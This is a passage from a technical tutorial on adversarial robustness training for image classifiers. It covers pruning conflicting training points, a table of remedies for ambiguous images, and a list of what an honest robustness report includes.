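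Pruning handles isolated labelling mistakes well. In the earlier example on a line, the mislabelled point at 0.30 conflicts with every correctly labelled point from 0.20 to 0.40. If there are several of these correct points, pruning removes the mislabelled one and keeps the rest. But the points at 0.48 and 0.55 are both correctly labelled, and pruning can remove either one, which discards good information.

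Pruning was designed for classifiers such as nearest neighbours and decision trees. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that, with unlimited data, certain such classifiers reach the best possible robust accuracy after pruning. The proof does not cover neural networks. Pruning would also remove almost nothing from the standard image datasets, which contain very few conflicting pairs at the usual radii. It does not help with an image whose ball crosses the true boundary without touching another training image's ball.

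If an engineer removes all the unclear handwriting from the training set by hand, the network learns nothing about it, but users will still write that way. It is usually better to correct wrong labels and delete only images that show no recognisable class. The engineer can leave other doubtful images in the ordinary loss and remove the constraint on them by setting their radius to zero.

### Choosing a remedy and reporting it

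The best remedy depends on what people find when they check the candidate images and their perturbed copies:

| Finding | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | Correct it and keep the full radius | Takes human labour |
| The image shows no recognisable class | Remove it from training | The network may still meet such images in use |
| The image is clear, but its class changes within ε | Give it a smaller radius | Less protection at that image |
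| People disagree about the original | Use a soft label and a small or zero radius | Needs many labels per image |
| The image shows two of the classes | Allow a set of labels | The user must be able to act on a set |
| The image and its copies are clear, but the network fails | Keep the full constraint, and consider more weight | May use capacity needed elsewhere |

If there is no budget for human checks, TRADES is a reasonable choice because it requires no decisions about individual images. The engineer can train with several values of β and choose one using held-out data. Adaptive radii are worth trying when clean accuracy matters more, as long as they have a minimum.

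Relaxing the constraint during training does not justify relaxing the test. Suppose 60 of 1,000 test images are ambiguous, and a network is robust and correct on 500 of the 940 clear images and 12 of the ambiguous ones. Its robust accuracy is 51.2% on all the images and 53.2% on the clear ones. An engineer who reports only the second figure gains two points without improving the network. A report on a network trained this way should therefore include:

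- clean and robust accuracy on all test images at one fixed radius, using AutoAttack or a stronger attack;
- the same figures for clear and ambiguous images separately, with people deciding which are which before they see the network's results;
- how many training images received a smaller radius, a soft label or no constraint, broken down by class, since the relaxation may fall mostly on one class;
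- the distribution of radii, if they differ between images;
- how often the network abstains and how many labels its answers contain, along with its accuracy when it must name a single class.
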